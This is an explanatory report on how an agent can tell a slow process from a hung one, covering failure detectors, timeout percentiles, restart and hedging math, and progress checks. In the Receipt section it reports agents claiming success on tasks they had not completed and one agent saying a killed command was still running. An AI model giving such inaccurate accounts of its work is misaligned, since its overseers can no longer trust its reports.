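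A message from a suspected member can clear it only if the message is newer than the suspicion. SWIM therefore gives each member an *incarnation number*, which only that member can raise. When a member receives a message that marks it as suspected, it raises its number and sends out the new one, which overrides any suspicion with a lower number. This prevents a delayed suspicion from overriding more recent evidence that the member is alive.

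### When the observer is the slow one

SWIM's suspicion step still depends on the observer working normally. If the observer's machine is overloaded, replies may arrive on time but sit unread until the timer expires. *Lifeguard* (2017) describes this problem in Consul, a tool that uses SWIM to keep track of servers. The overload had causes such as bursts of web traffic, attacks that flooded servers with requests, and video conversion jobs that used up the processor. Consul sometimes switched a healthy server's status back and forth between "failed" and "healthy", and each switch could set off resource-intensive work such as moving data.

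In one experiment with 100 virtual machines, a single overloaded machine caused false reports of failure. With four overloaded machines, even healthy machines issued hundreds of false reports about other healthy machines, because reports spread through the group.

The *Lifeguard* extension makes each observer keep a score of its own health, from 0 to 8. The score falls by one after each successful check. It rises by one when a check fails, when the observer has to refute a suspicion against itself, or when a helper fails to report back. The observer multiplies its normal timeout by the score plus one. A half-second timeout becomes 2 seconds at a score of 3 and 4.5 seconds at the maximum.

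In ordinary SWIM, a helper that gets no answer from the target stays silent, so the observer can't tell whether the target is dead or its own connection is bad. Under *Lifeguard*, the helper tells the observer that it has had no answer so far. If these messages arrive, the observer is receiving replies normally, and the target is probably at fault. If they don't arrive either, the problem may be with the observer itself.

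The timeout for a suspicion starts long and gets shorter as other members independently report the same suspicion, reaching its minimum after three such reports. An observer that is cut off receives no reports, so it waits the full timeout. Any member that pings a suspect includes the suspicion in the message, so that the suspect can respond sooner.

The evaluation used 128 members and repeatedly blocked the messages of up to 32 of them:

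| | SWIM | SWIM with Lifeguard |
|---|---|---|
| False reports about healthy members | 339,002 | 5,193 |
| Of these, reports by healthy members | 1,326 | 25 |
| Median time to detect a real fault | 12.44 s | 12.45 s |
| Time within which 99.9% of faults were detected | 19.4 s | 21.2 s |

More than 99% of SWIM's false reports came from members that were themselves slow. Correcting for this removed over 98% of the false reports and hardly changed the median detection time. With more aggressive settings, *Lifeguard* cut the median by about 45%, and healthy members still made 68% fewer false reports than under SWIM. It avoided the usual trade-off between speed and accuracy because observers were using information that they had previously ignored. *Gossip Protocol*, in the manual for Serf, another tool that uses SWIM, overstates this by claiming that Lifeguard "completely resolves" the problem,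 since some false reports remained.

An agent can apply the same idea with a control test. If a remote migration stops responding, the agent can contact another server that it has good reason to think is up. If that server doesn't respond either, the problem is more likely to be the agent's own connection.

### Percentiles and time limits inside other time limits

An engineer who has records of past durations can choose an acceptable rate of false timeouts and use the records to find the matching timeout. If one false timeout in a hundred healthy runs is acceptable, the timeout should be the 99th percentile, the duration within which 99% of healthy runs finish. For the migration, that is 60 minutes. Das and colleagues suggest basing SWIM's ping timeout on the average or a percentile of round-trip times.

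Paxson and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to set TCP's timeout for new connections, when the sender has not yet measured the round-trip time. They lowered the standard timeout from 3 seconds to 1. In a large study, more than 97.5% of connections had round trips shorter than a second. The remaining 2.5% or so would always resend their opening message, even if it wasn't lost. This does little harm, since it adds only one small message and a slower start. To limit the harm, a connection whose opening message times out goes back to a 3-second timeout when it begins to send data.

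Traffic records from several networks show how often the shorter timeout would have caused needless resends. On most of the networks, it would have done so on fewer than 0.1% of connections, but on Dartmouth College's wireless network the figure was about 1.1%. A percentile holds only for conditions like those it was measured in, so an agent shouldn't assume that a limit that suits a fast laptop will suit a busy shared server.

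Percentiles can also be wrong when the timeout affects the records. Suppose an agent kills migrations at 25 minutes and logs only the durations of those that finish. The slowest 10% of healthy runs never enter the log, so the log's 99th percentile will be slightly under 25 minutes. If the agent adopts that as its new limit and repeats this, the limit will keep falling. The agent should instead record each killed run as "longer than 25 minutes" and include it in the calculation.

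A time limit often contains other time limits, and it has to leave room for everything within it. In SWIM, a direct ping takes one round trip and a ping through a helper takes two, so each round must last at least three times the estimated round-trip time. In *Lifeguard*, if a helper has had no answer by 80% of the ping timeout, it reports this then, which leaves the last 20% for the report to travel back.

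Agents can easily set an outer time limit that is shorter than the waits inside it. Suppose a migration script waits up to 15 minutes for a lock and then exits with a message naming the user who holds it. If the harness stops the command after 10 minutes, the agent sees a timeout instead of that message. Retries cause a similar problem. A program that waits 1 second for a reply, then 2, then 4, needs 7 seconds for all three attempts. An outer limit of 5 seconds cuts off the third, which had the best chance of success if the server was just slow. It is safer to set one deadline for the whole task and tell each inner step how much time remains.

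### Why one-off jobs are harder

All these methods rely on many small, similar events. TCP gets a stream of acknowledgements and SWIM a stream of replies, but a migration that prints nothing produces only one event, its end. An observer can apply the φ formula to whole runs instead of heartbeats, calculating φ as −log₁₀ S(t). The *survival function* S(t) is the share of healthy runs still unfinished after time t, and it is difficult to know.

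One problem is the lack of history. Hayashibara and colleagues used the last 1,000 heartbeats in most of their tests and discarded the results from before that window was full. They found that longer records gave fewer mistakes. Collecting 1,000 heartbeats takes less than two minutes at ten per second, but collecting 1,000 runs of a nightly migration would take almost three years.

A short history limits how confident an observer can be. If an agent has records of n healthy runs under the same conditions, the chance that the next healthy run will take longer than all of them is 1/(n + 1). With nine past runs, a job that has already run longer than all of them has a φ of only about 1. Reaching a φ of 2 this way takes 99 past runs, and reaching 3 takes 999. To be more confident than this, an observer has to assume something about the shape of the distribution of run times.

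Chen and colleagues offer a cautious alternative that uses only the mean and the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. Whatever the shape of the distribution, the probability of a duration longer than t is at most

variance ÷ (variance + (t − mean)²), for any t above the mean.

Suppose healthy migrations take 15 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 12 minutes. The formula shows that at most 7% take longer than an hour, though the true figure in this example is 1%. An agent that doesn't know the distribution would have to wait about 134 minutes, instead of 60, to guarantee a false-timeout rate of 1%. The mean and variance are also uncertain when they come from a handful of runs.

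With just one earlier run, TCP's formula sets the timeout at three times that run's duration, because it adds four times the estimated variation, which starts at half the duration. A migration that once took 12 minutes would get a timeout of 36 minutes. Tripling is a reasonable first guess for network replies, but nothing in the standard suggests that it works for migrations. A bad guess also does less harm in TCP, where a needless resend usually adds only one small message and the next measurements soon correct the estimate, whereas an agent that kills a migration too early may lose hours of work.

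The other problem is that the duration depends on the input. Ten earlier migrations of a table with 2 million rows are a poor guide to migrating one with 20 million. If the time grows in proportion to the number of rows, a job that used to take 12 minutes will now take two hours, and an observer who uses the old 99th percentile of 60 minutes as the cutoff will mistake a healthy run for a failed one. Recording minutes per million rows would be better, though some operations slow down disproportionately once the data no longer fits in memory. The load on the machine also matters, as the tenfold difference in Liu and colleagues' replayed commands showed.

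A long job that reports progress provides timing data as it runs. A migration that prints a line after every 10,000 rows gives the agent 200 measurements over 2 million rows, and the agent can use them to estimate the usual gap between lines on the current machine under the current load. The gaps may still change abruptly, for example when the migration finishes copying rows and starts to build an index. A detector trained on the copying phase would treat the first long silence of the indexing phase as a failure.

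## When does killing and restarting beat waiting?

Killing and restarting a silent process beats waiting if the process is probably hung, or if a new attempt would probably finish sooner than the current one. To judge whether the process is hung, an observer needs to know how common hangs are. To judge whether a new attempt would be faster, the observer needs to know why the current one is slow.

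### The probability that a process is hung

Let p be the share of all runs that hang at the start and never finish. After t minutes, all of these are still silent. The remaining 1 − p of runs are healthy, and a share S(t) of those are still going. The probability that a run is hung, given that it has been silent for t minutes, is therefore

p ÷ (p + (1 − p)S(t)).

In the migration example, p is 0.05 and S(25) is 0.1, so the probability at 25 minutes is 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.095), or about 34%. The table also shows the result if hangs were rarer or more common:

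| Silent for | Healthy runs still going | If 0.5% of runs hang | If 5% hang | If 20% hang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 50% | 1% | 10% | 33% |
| 25 minutes | 10% | 5% | 34% | 71% |
| 60 minutes | 1% | 33% | 84% | 96% |
| 120 minutes | 0.2% | 72% | 96% | 99% |

An hour of silence is therefore strong evidence of a hang in an unreliable system and fairly weak evidence in a reliable one. The formula uses only silence, so an agent that also inspects the process can judge more accurately whether it has hung.

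Each one-point increase in the suspicion level φ multiplies the odds of a hang by ten. The odds that the migration has hung start at 1 to 19. At 60 minutes φ is 2, so the odds are 100 to 19, or the 84% shown in the table. *Optimally Self-Healing IoT Choreographies* (2019), which presents a failure detector for networks of small devices, describes φ itself as the probability that a node has crashed, although its formula does not include p.

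Estimating p is hard. Medical statisticians have a similar problem with patients who may never relapse. *Dynamic Prediction in Mixture Cure Models* describes a model that divides patients into "cured" and "uncured", and its overall survival function has the same form as the denominator of the formula above. *Survival Extrapolation Incorporating General Population Mortality* warns that the estimated share of cured patients can be unstable and very sensitive to errors in the model. An agent that kills every migration at 60 minutes can't work out p from its records either, unless it lets some run longer, because the records don't show which of the roughly 60 killed runs per thousand were among the 50 or so that were hung.

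### How sure to be before killing

Suppose that killing a healthy migration does 20 times as much harm as waiting on a hung one. If the probability of a hang is P, the expected harm is 20 × (1 − P) from killing and P from waiting, so killing is better only if P is above 20/21, or about 95%. *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) gives the general threshold for a choice between two options as the harm of a false alarm (here, killing a healthy migration) divided by the combined harm of a false alarm and a miss (waiting on a hung one).

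At 60 minutes, the agent should still wait, even though the migration is 84% likely to be hung. Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that it can be right to act as if the less likely possibility were true. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large card payment, even though it is probably legitimate, because approving a fraudulent one would be so expensive.

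The migration reaches the 95% threshold when only about 0.26% of healthy runs are still going. If the share falls smoothly between the known percentiles, this happens at about 110 minutes. The right moment to kill depends heavily on both p and the cost ratio:

| Share of runs that hang | Wrong kill costs the same as a needless wait | 5 times as much | 20 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 86 minutes | over 2 hours | over 2 hours |
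| 5% | 35 minutes | 59 minutes | 110 minutes |
| 20% | 18 minutes | 36 minutes | 57 minutes |

Ling and Sheng note that prior probabilities and costs are interchangeable. In the table, raising the hang rate from 5% to 20% has almost the same effect as cutting the cost ratio from 20 to 5. An agent can therefore err as badly by misjudging how often jobs hang as by misjudging the damage a kill would do.

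The costs are easy to get wrong. Elkan recommends measuring all of them from the same baseline, the state before the decision. A well-known data set on bank loans breaks this rule by listing a cost of 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one, although the bank has the same amount of money after either refusal. An agent would make a similar mistake if it counted the half-changed tables as a cost of killing a healthy migration but not of killing a hung one.

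The agent should also count all the time it would otherwise spend waiting, not just the time until its next check. An agent that compares killing the process with waiting three more minutes will decide every time that three minutes is short, and will wait much longer than it should.

### The average time with restarts

A restart can also help when nothing has hung. Suppose an agent kills and restarts any attempt that hasn't finished after t minutes, and cleaning up and relaunching takes c minutes. From here on, F(t) is the share of all attempts that finish within t minutes, and S(t) is the share that don't, including any that hang.

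- An attempt lasts, on average, the integral of S from 0 to t, because S(u) is the chance that it is still running at minute u.
- It fails to finish in time with probability S(t), which adds c minutes.
- The agent needs 1/F(t) attempts on average.

The expected total time is therefore

(∫₀ᵗ S(u) du + c × S(t)) ÷ F(t).

*Mean-performance of sharp restart I* (Eliazar and Reuveni, 2020) analyzes this formula for restarts that take no time. It also cites a result that supports using a fixed time limit. If any schedule of restarts shortens the average time, some fixed limit shortens it at least as much.

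If a job takes 10 minutes in 90% of runs and 200 minutes in the other 10%, it takes 29 minutes on average without restarts. If each restart adds 5 minutes of overhead and the agent restarts every run that is still going just after minute 10, the average falls to (10 + 5 × 0.1) ÷ 0.9, or about 11.7 minutes. Restarting would still be faster on average if the overhead were two and a half hours, because a run that passes minute 10 has another 190 minutes to go.

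Restarts help even more when there is a deadline. The job misses a one-hour deadline 10% of the time without restarts, but only 0.01% of the time with them, because the agent can fit in four attempts and all four would have to be slow. *Tail-behavior roadmap for sharp restart* (2020) gives an example in which restarts make extreme delays far rarer while slightly raising the average time. Restarting may therefore be the better choice when avoiding extreme delays matters more than the average time.

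A limit that is too short does far more harm here than one that is too long. Restarting at minute 20 instead of minute 10 raises the average from 11.7 to 12.8 minutes, but restarting at minute 9 means the job never finishes. *Straggler Mitigation at Scale* (2019), a study of computing jobs split across many machines, makes the same point about relaunching a task before it could have finished.

### When restarting pays and when it never does

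Whether an agent should restart a run depends on the *hazard rate*, the chance that the run will finish in the next moment, given that it hasn't finished yet. If the hazard rate rises with time, the agent should keep waiting, because the longer a run has gone on, the closer it is to finishing. If the rate falls, a new attempt has better prospects than an old one. Wolter and Reinecke (2010) observe in *Stochastic Models for Dependable Services* that in practice the rate usually rises at first and then falls, so the best time to restart is somewhere after the peak.

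If restarting takes no time, the best time limit is at a point where the hazard rate equals one divided by the average total time with restarts. For example, if that average is 20 minutes, the agent should restart when the chance of finishing in the next minute has dropped to 5% and is still falling. If restarting does take time, that time is added to the 20 minutes, so the agent should wait until the chance is lower.

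Restarting never pays if run times follow an exponential distribution, because the hazard rate is then constant and a run that has lasted an hour has as long to go, on average, as one that has just begun. If the average run takes m minutes, the formula gives

m + c × S(t) ÷ F(t),

which is never less than m. For a job that averages 30 minutes, restarting every 10 minutes at a cost of 5 minutes raises the average to about 43. If restarts are free, they change nothing. Eliazar and Reuveni show that the exponential distribution is the only one for which this is true of every time limit. A job that always takes the same time is worse still, since any restart only delays it.

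Eliazar and Reuveni also give a test for when restarting helps. If restarts are free and the standard deviation of run times is larger than the average, some time limit will shorten the average time to finish. The job with 10-minute and 200-minute runs passes, with a standard deviation of 57 minutes and an average of 29. If some runs never finish, the average without restarts is infinite, and any time limit that lets some runs finish makes it finite.

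That is the case for the migration, where 5% of runs hang. Using the earlier percentiles and an average of 15 minutes for healthy runs, the expected total time comes out roughly as follows:

| Restart after | If a restart costs 5 minutes | If a restart costs 5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 27 minutes | 353 minutes |
| 25 minutes | 17 minutes | 67 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 18 minutes | 37 minutes |
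| 120 minutes | 22 minutes | 38 minutes |

If restarts are quick, 25 minutes is a good limit, even though about two-thirds of the runs it kills are healthy. If each restart requires a five-hour database restore, it is better to wait at least an hour. An agent should find out what a restart involves before choosing a time limit.

### When the new attempt would be just as slow

These calculations assume that how long one attempt takes is independent of how long the previous one took. Wolter and Reinecke tested this on web connections. Across more than 56,000 web addresses, most connections were set up quickly, but long delays clustered at multiples of three seconds, which was TCP's retransmission timeout. When they downloaded the same object twice in a row, a very slow connection was often followed by a fast one. The delays came largely from lost packets, and a second attempt usually doesn't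 lose the same packet.

A migration may be slow for a reason that restarting doesn't remove. If the larger table from the earlier example needs two hours and the agent kills every run after one hour, the migration will never finish. Each run will appear to hang, which will seem to confirm the agent's suspicion. A busy server may still be busy a minute later, and a restart adds to its work.

*Asymptotic Behavior of Total Times For Jobs That Must Start Over* (Asmussen, Fiorini and colleagues, 2007) analyzes jobs that must start from the beginning after each failure and need just as long every time. If failures occur at random, once an hour on average, a two-hour job takes about 6.4 hours in total. A ten-hour job takes about two and a half years, because it has to run for ten hours without a failure. If the ten-hour job saves its progress every hour, it takes only about 17 hours.

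Asmussen and colleagues prove that if there is no upper limit on the length of jobs, the total time always has a *heavy tail*, meaning that extremely long times are much more common than under an exponential distribution. The average total time can even be infinite. *Asymptotic efficiency of restart and checkpointing* (2018) likewise finds that this depends on how the longest jobs compare with the longest gaps between failures. A fixed time limit is worse for long jobs than random failures are, because a long job has some chance of finishing before a random failure occurs.

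A second attempt can help an agent work out why the first was slow. In the example with 10-minute and 200-minute runs, the second attempt has a 10% chance of being slow if run times are independent, but is certain to be slow if the input is the cause. A second slow run therefore multiplies by ten the odds that the input is the cause. The agent should then allow more time instead of trying again with the same limit.

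### Restarting without knowing the run times

An agent often has no records to help it choose a time limit. If it knows only the median duration of all runs, including hangs, it can restart any run that reaches the median. Half of the attempts will finish by then, so it needs two attempts on average, and the expected time is at most twice the median plus the time for one restart. *Choosing restart strategy at partial knowledge of process statistics* (2023) derives upper bounds of this kind from the median and other simple statistics.

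Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman proposed a schedule in 1993 that requires no knowledge of the run times at all. The lengths of the attempts, in some chosen unit of time, are

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

Each extension of the sequence repeats everything so far and then adds twice the largest number. Each length appears twice as often as the next one up, so the schedule spends about equal time on each. It therefore keeps including short attempts, in case the job only needs a lucky run, while gradually allowing longer ones in case it needs more time.

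If the best possible schedule for a job averages a time of L, this one averages at most about L × log L, up to a constant factor. *Faster Motion Planning via Restarts* (2025), which uses restarts to speed up programs that plan a robot's movements, notes that no method can guarantee a better bound for every job without knowing the distribution of run times. Knowing the run times still helps. *Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts* (2017) says that a well-chosen fixed limit can beat the schedule by at least that logarithmic factor, but that a badly chosen strategy can be much worse than never restarting.

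A simpler alternative to Luby's schedule is to double the limit after each attempt. Suppose a migration always needs two hours and the agent starts with a limit of 15 minutes. If the agent doubles the limit, it stops the migration after 15, 30 and 60 minutes, then finishes on the fourth attempt, after a total of 3 hours and 45 minutes. Luby's schedule doesn't allow two hours until the fifteenth attempt, so the migration finishes after eight hours, not counting the time taken by 14 restarts.

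Doubling the time limit after each failed attempt does badly if attempts often hang at random. If half of all attempts hang and the others take 10 minutes, each further attempt is half as likely to be needed as the one before, but its limit is twice as long. Every possible attempt then adds the same amount to the average total time, so the average is infinite. Luby's schedule avoids this because it keeps returning to short attempts. It suits small computations whose running time depends on chance, whereas doubling is better for a job that is probably slow because of its input. Neither schedule is a good idea if each restart requires hours of repair.

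### Starting a second copy without killing the first

An agent that doesn't know why a job is slow can sometimes avoid choosing between killing it and waiting. It can start a second copy elsewhere, leave the first one running, and use whichever result arrives first. Engineers at Google call this a *hedged request* when the job is a request to a server.

If one request in a hundred is slow on each server, a task that needs answers from 100 servers will be slow 63% of the time. According to *Doing Redundant Work to Speed Up Distributed Queries*, Jeff Dean reported that 95% of requests to Google's BigTable database finished within 24 milliseconds, but the 99.9th percentile was 994 milliseconds.

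Sending every request twice would double the load, so the client waits before it sends the second copy. If it waits until the 95th percentile of normal response times, it adds about 5% more requests. In one Google benchmark, a program read 1,000 values spread across 100 servers and sent a second request whenever the first went unanswered for 10 milliseconds. This cut the 99.9th percentile of the time to read all the values from 1,800 milliseconds to 74, with 2% more requests. The database Cassandra and the programming toolkit Akka later added similar features.

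Google also uses *tied requests*, in which two servers receive the same request at nearly the same time and each copy identifies the other server. The server that starts first sends the other a cancellation message. In a test on a mostly idle group of machines, this reduced the median time to read a file by 16% and the 99.9th percentile by 38%, while increasing disk use by less than 1%.

Hedging is a little slower than restarting if attempts are fresh draws, but much safer if they aren't. In the example with 10-minute and 200-minute runs, suppose that setting up the second copy also takes 5 minutes and that the two copies don't slow each other down:

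| What the agent does at minute 10 | Average time if attempts are fresh draws | If the input makes some jobs slow |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 29 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Kill and restart | 11.7 minutes | One job in ten never finishes |
| Start a second copy | about 13 minutes | 29 minutes |

Hedging needs spare capacity. *When Do Redundant Requests Reduce Latency?* (2013) found in simulations that, for several distributions of service times, extra copies of a request slowed things down above a certain load. A copy also needs a reasonable chance of being faster than the original. If both depend on the same overloaded disk, the second is likely to be slow too. *Efficient Replication for Straggler Mitigation in Distributed Computing* (2020) examined records of ten real computing jobs. In four, very long task times were rare, and the jobs finished soonest with no duplicate tasks. The other six had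 heavy tails and finished soonest with moderate duplication.

The request should also only read data or be safe to carry out twice. A web search meets this condition, but a migration changes the database. Even an idempotent migration may not be safe to hedge, because a job that can safely run twice in a row may still fail or damage data when two copies run at the same time.

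## Which checks tell a slow process from a hung one?

The best check is whether the process has done more of its work since the last look. Many common checks show only that the process exists or can answer a message, which may be true of both slow and hung processes.

### Signs of life and signs of progress

A *sign of life* shows that some part of a process is still running. For example, the process appears in the operating system's process list, answers a ping or sends heartbeats. A *sign of progress* shows that the work has advanced. For example, a migration has written more rows, or a long calculation has saved a later checkpoint.

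*Understanding, Detecting and Localizing Partial Failures in Large System Software* (Lou, Huang and Smith, 2020) examines 100 failures in which part of a server program broke but the program kept running. In 48 of them, some function was stuck while the program could still send heartbeats on time. *Capturing and Enhancing In Situ System Observability for Failure Detection* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2018) describes such a case in ZooKeeper, a program that helps groups of servers coordinate. The lead server kept exchanging heartbeats with the others, but clients couldn't write any data. A network problem had stalled the lead server in a section of code that only one part of the program can run at a time.

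Checking for progress requires two readings, taken far enough apart for a slow process to have advanced. *ARGUS* (2026) describes an AI training job on about 4,000 graphics processors that slowed from about 4 seconds per step to more than 200. An agent that read the step counter once a minute could have seen the same number three times in a row and concluded that the job had hung. The job returned to normal speed after its operators removed the slow machines.

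### What one look at the row counter is worth

After 25 minutes of silence, the probability that the migration has hung is 34%. Suppose the agent now reads the migration's row counter twice, a minute apart, and that the counter advances in 80% of healthy runs and 1% of hung ones. The 95 healthy and 50 hung runs per thousand that are still going then divide as follows:

| Row counter | Healthy runs | Hung runs | Probability of a hang |
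|---|---|---|---|
| Advances | 76 | 0.5 | under 1% |
| Stands still | 19 | 49.5 | 72% |

An advancing row counter is much stronger evidence than a motionless one. An advancing counter multiplies the odds that the run is healthy by 80, while a motionless counter multiplies the odds of a hang by only about 5, because healthy runs also stop adding rows at times, for example while they build an index.

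If the agent kills a process only when the probability of a hang reaches 95%, as in the earlier example, it should keep waiting at minute 25 whether or not the counter moves. But if the same percentages apply at minute 60, a motionless counter raises the probability of a hang from 84% to 96%, so the agent can kill the process about 50 minutes earlier than it could based on silence alone.

An agent learns less from reading the counter again a minute later than it did from the first reading, because an index build that kept the counter from changing for one minute will probably do the same for the next. The agent would learn more from a different check, such as the database's list of active operations.

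The agent also needs to know what the counter counts. In many databases, other users can't see new rows until the transaction is complete, so a count of the new table's rows may stay at zero throughout a healthy run. A counter of attempted writes, however, can keep rising even when the migration is stuck retrying the same failed batch.

### What an observer on the same machine can read

If a job reports no progress, an agent on the same machine can still look at what the process is doing. For example, it can check which *system call* the process is in, meaning its current request to the operating system, such as to read a file.

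| Reading | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Processor time | The program is computing | An endless loop also uses processor time, and a healthy program that is waiting for a disk uses almost none |
| Disk and network activity | Data is moving | A program can repeat a failed request forever, and a long calculation in memory moves no data |
| Current system call | The program is waiting for a file, a connection or a timer | The wait looks the same whether the reply will come in a minute or never |
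| Locks | Another process holds something this one needs | The wait may end soon, unless the holder is hung or the two are deadlocked |
| Standard input, where programs normally receive typed text | The program needs an answer | Some programs read passwords directly from the terminal instead |

The agent should check the process that does the work, which may not be the one it started. A migration script, for example, often sends a command to the database and waits for the reply. Even in a healthy run, the script may use almost no processor time and spend 25 minutes in a single network read, so the agent should look at activity on the database server instead.

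In AI training, many processors do similar work and regularly exchange results, so comparing them can help separate a hang from a slowdown. *CCL-D* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts the send and receive operations on each processor. In a hang, some processors fall behind in the count and never catch up, while in a slowdown all of them may reach the usual count, but more slowly. Gu and colleagues also compared stack traces, which list the functions a program is currently executing. This revealed hangs but not slowdowns, because slow and normal processors were executing the same functions.

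Their detector still uses a timeout to decide that a job has hung. They set it at five minutes to allow for normal pauses, such as saving a checkpoint, and found that 97% of the cases that exceeded it could not recover, so killing every such job would be a mistake about 3% of the time. That figure comes from one company's machines and is weak evidence about other kinds of job.

Logs often reveal a training hang long after it begins. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) reports that a hung job writes nothing until a timeout of 30 or 60 minutes expires, although a sharp drop in network traffic can reveal the problem sooner. The paper counts 5,506 hangs in three months, 9.9% of all training incidents. The timeout message can also point to the wrong machine, since the first processor to report a timeout may be a healthy one waiting for another. *SCOUT* (2026)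 describes a system that does not rely on this message. Each processor records its latest step and operation outside the training process, so the record remains readable after training stops.

### Commands that wait for an answer

A program waiting for an answer can look hung, or even finished, depending on how the harness handles its input. Yang and colleagues found that seven of eight harnesses close a command's input when no terminal is attached. Of the 156 invocations they tested with closed input, 81 failed with an error, which at least gives the agent a reason to look again.

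The 18 commands that reported success without acting are more dangerous. For example, a file-deletion command that normally asks for confirmation left the files in place, and a command to clear unused Docker data removed nothing. Another 12 acted without asking for their usual confirmation, and one of these created a security key with an empty passphrase.

If the harness keeps the input open instead, the program waits for an answer. Yang and colleagues found 1,345 such waits in public records of agents' work. In the logs of six developers, agents issued 2,910 commands just to check whether a process was still alive. That check can't distinguish a working program from one waiting for an answer. Agents are also sometimes wrong about whether a process is alive. In one test, the harness killed a 100-second command after 10 to 14 seconds, and the agent reported that it was still running.

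Their detector is part of a tool called Receipt, which keeps the input open and works as follows:

1. Every tenth of a second, it looks at each thread, a part of the program that can run independently. It reads the thread's current system call, the inputs or connections that call is waiting on, and the processor time used.
2. It treats a thread as possibly waiting for an answer if the thread is waiting on input that Receipt controls and is not also waiting for data from elsewhere, such as a network connection.
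3. It confirms the wait if this continues for a second while the program prints nothing and the thread uses almost no processor time.
4. It gives the agent the program's name and its last line of output, which is usually the question. It also reports whether it has stopped the program, and warns that any earlier effects are unverified.

Receipt detected 85% of the waits at a terminal, while two methods that only read the output text detected about two-thirds. Three of the commands that Receipt missed showed a spinning progress symbol while they waited for an answer.

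To measure the effect on agents, Yang and colleagues wrote pairs of tasks that differ only in whether a program asks a question before the required action. Five language models each attempted 15 of the tasks that include a question, three times per task, for 225 runs per setup. A *false success* is a run in which the agent claimed to have finished but had not achieved the required result.

| Setup | Successes | False successes | Median run time | Tokens used |
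|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed input | 153 | 34 | 53 s | 4.4 million |
| Plain terminal | 158 | 28 | 105 s | 10.4 million |
| Receipt, with only a notice that it interrupted the command | 162 | 20 | 66 s | 7.8 million |
| Receipt, with the full report | 176 | 9 | 62 s | 7.9 million |

At a plain terminal, agents used 2.9 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) on tasks with a question as on the matching tasks without one. Receipt used about a quarter fewer tokens than the plain terminal, but nearly 80% more than closed input. Closed input uses fewer tokens partly because some commands return at once without doing the work.

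The last two rows show the value of telling the agent what the program was waiting for, since the detector and the rule for interrupting commands are the same in both. A further test with identical input and output connections gave a similar gain, from 161 successes to 174. The benefit varied by model. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, for example, succeeded in 40 of 45 runs with either version. All five models date from 2024, so current ones may recover better from a bare notice, but even a better model can't read a question that the harness doesn't pass on.

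An open terminal is also risky because some harnesses type the agent's next command without waiting for the last one to finish. In one migration task, the script displayed a question just before the harness typed a command to change directory. The script read the command as the answer and rebuilt the database. Receipt holds back such input until the agent has seen the question. In one such harness, an agent completed all 25 tasks that involved a question when it used Receipt, and 17 when it didn't.

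Receipt can detect only that a program is waiting for input. If it is computing or waiting for a network reply, the agent still needs a sign of progress to judge whether the program has hung.

### When the monitor and the users disagree

A component can pass its health checks while the people or programs that use it see errors and delays. Peng Huang and colleagues called this *gray failure* in a 2017 paper. A 2019 summary of that paper, *Paper review. Gray Failure*, lists examples such as random packet loss, unreliable disks and memory leaks. The health check passes because it doesn't use the part of the system that has broken. For instance, a ping to a database server doesn't test whether the database can write to its disk.

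One remedy is to collect evidence from the programs that use the component. Huang and colleagues built a system called Panorama, in which programs report errors they encounter when sending requests to each other. It detected all 15 real gray failures the researchers reproduced, each in less than 7 seconds. Existing detectors caught only one within 300 seconds.

What users see can mislead too. If a queue accepts requests for a component that has failed, the sender sees a success. An agent that submits a job and gets the reply "accepted" may have learned only that the queue works.

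Lou and colleagues later compared several kinds of check on 22 partial failures, including problems inside a program that its users might not notice. They also built a watchdog that regularly runs simplified copies of the program's operations. If the program writes to a disk, for example, the watchdog tries a small write to the same disk and reports a problem if the write takes too long.

| Check | Failures detected, of 22 | Highest rate of false alarms per check |
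|---|---|---|
| Built-in heartbeat | 0 | not given |
| Artificial requests to the program | 3 | 0% |
| Responses seen by clients | 7 | not given |
| Memory, disk and other resources | 9 | 6.3% |
| Logs and health statistics | 11 | 9.6% |
| Watchdog that imitates the program | 20 | 1.2% |

The watchdog's lead may be smaller on other failures, because its designers chose the test cases and had studied seven of them beforehand. It also raises false alarms, and with one check a second, a rate of 1.2% means about 43 an hour. A further check before each alarm cut the highest rate to 0.07%, or about three an hour.

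An agent waiting on a database migration can run a watchdog-style check by writing a row to a scratch table in the same database. If the write stalls, the server or its disk probably has a problem that restarting the migration won't fix. If the write succeeds, the server is working, but the migration may still be deadlocked.

### Hardware that slows down without failing

Slow hardware can make a healthy program look hung. *Fail-Slow at Scale* (Gunawi, Suminto and colleagues, 2018) collects 114 reports from 14 institutions of hardware that kept working at much less than its normal speed. Vibration cut one disk's speed about a thousandfold, to 100 kilobytes a second. A software fault slowed a network card from a billion bits a second to a thousand, so a transfer that normally takes one second would take more than 11 days.

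These faults were hard to find. Engineers identified 1% of them within minutes and 10% within hours, while 18% took weeks and 23% took months. The time was unknown for 37%. The engineers reported incidents they remembered because they were severe, so the reports can't be used to estimate how common slow hardware is.

Even a progress report can hide the cause of a slowdown if it combines separate transfers into one measure. In an example from Gunawi and colleagues, two tasks each read data from the same two machines, one of which has a slow network card. Both tasks slow down equally, so a scheduler that checks for one task lagging behind the other detects no problem. If each task reported its two transfers separately, the reports would show which machine was slow. In an experiment with 30 machines, one faulty network card reduced the group's output from 170 jobs an hour to 1 within four hours,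 because slow jobs occupied places that other jobs needed.

Slowness is common in large training jobs, so an observer should expect it. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025) found that slow workers delayed 42.5% of the jobs it traced and wasted 10.4% of their allocated processor hours. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites another study of very large clusters, in which 59% of jobs using 512 to 1,024 processors had slow workers, and these jobs took about 35% longer on average. The main causes in the first study were uneven division of the work and pauses to free unused memory, so hardware is often not the cause.

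### Startup, readiness and liveness

Kubernetes uses three kinds of check, called *probes*, because a failed check doesn't always call for a restart.

| Probe | Question it answers | What Kubernetes does if it fails repeatedly |
|---|---|---|
| Startup | Has the program finished starting? | Kills it, and usually starts it again |
| Readiness | Can it accept requests now? | Stops sending it requests but leaves it running |
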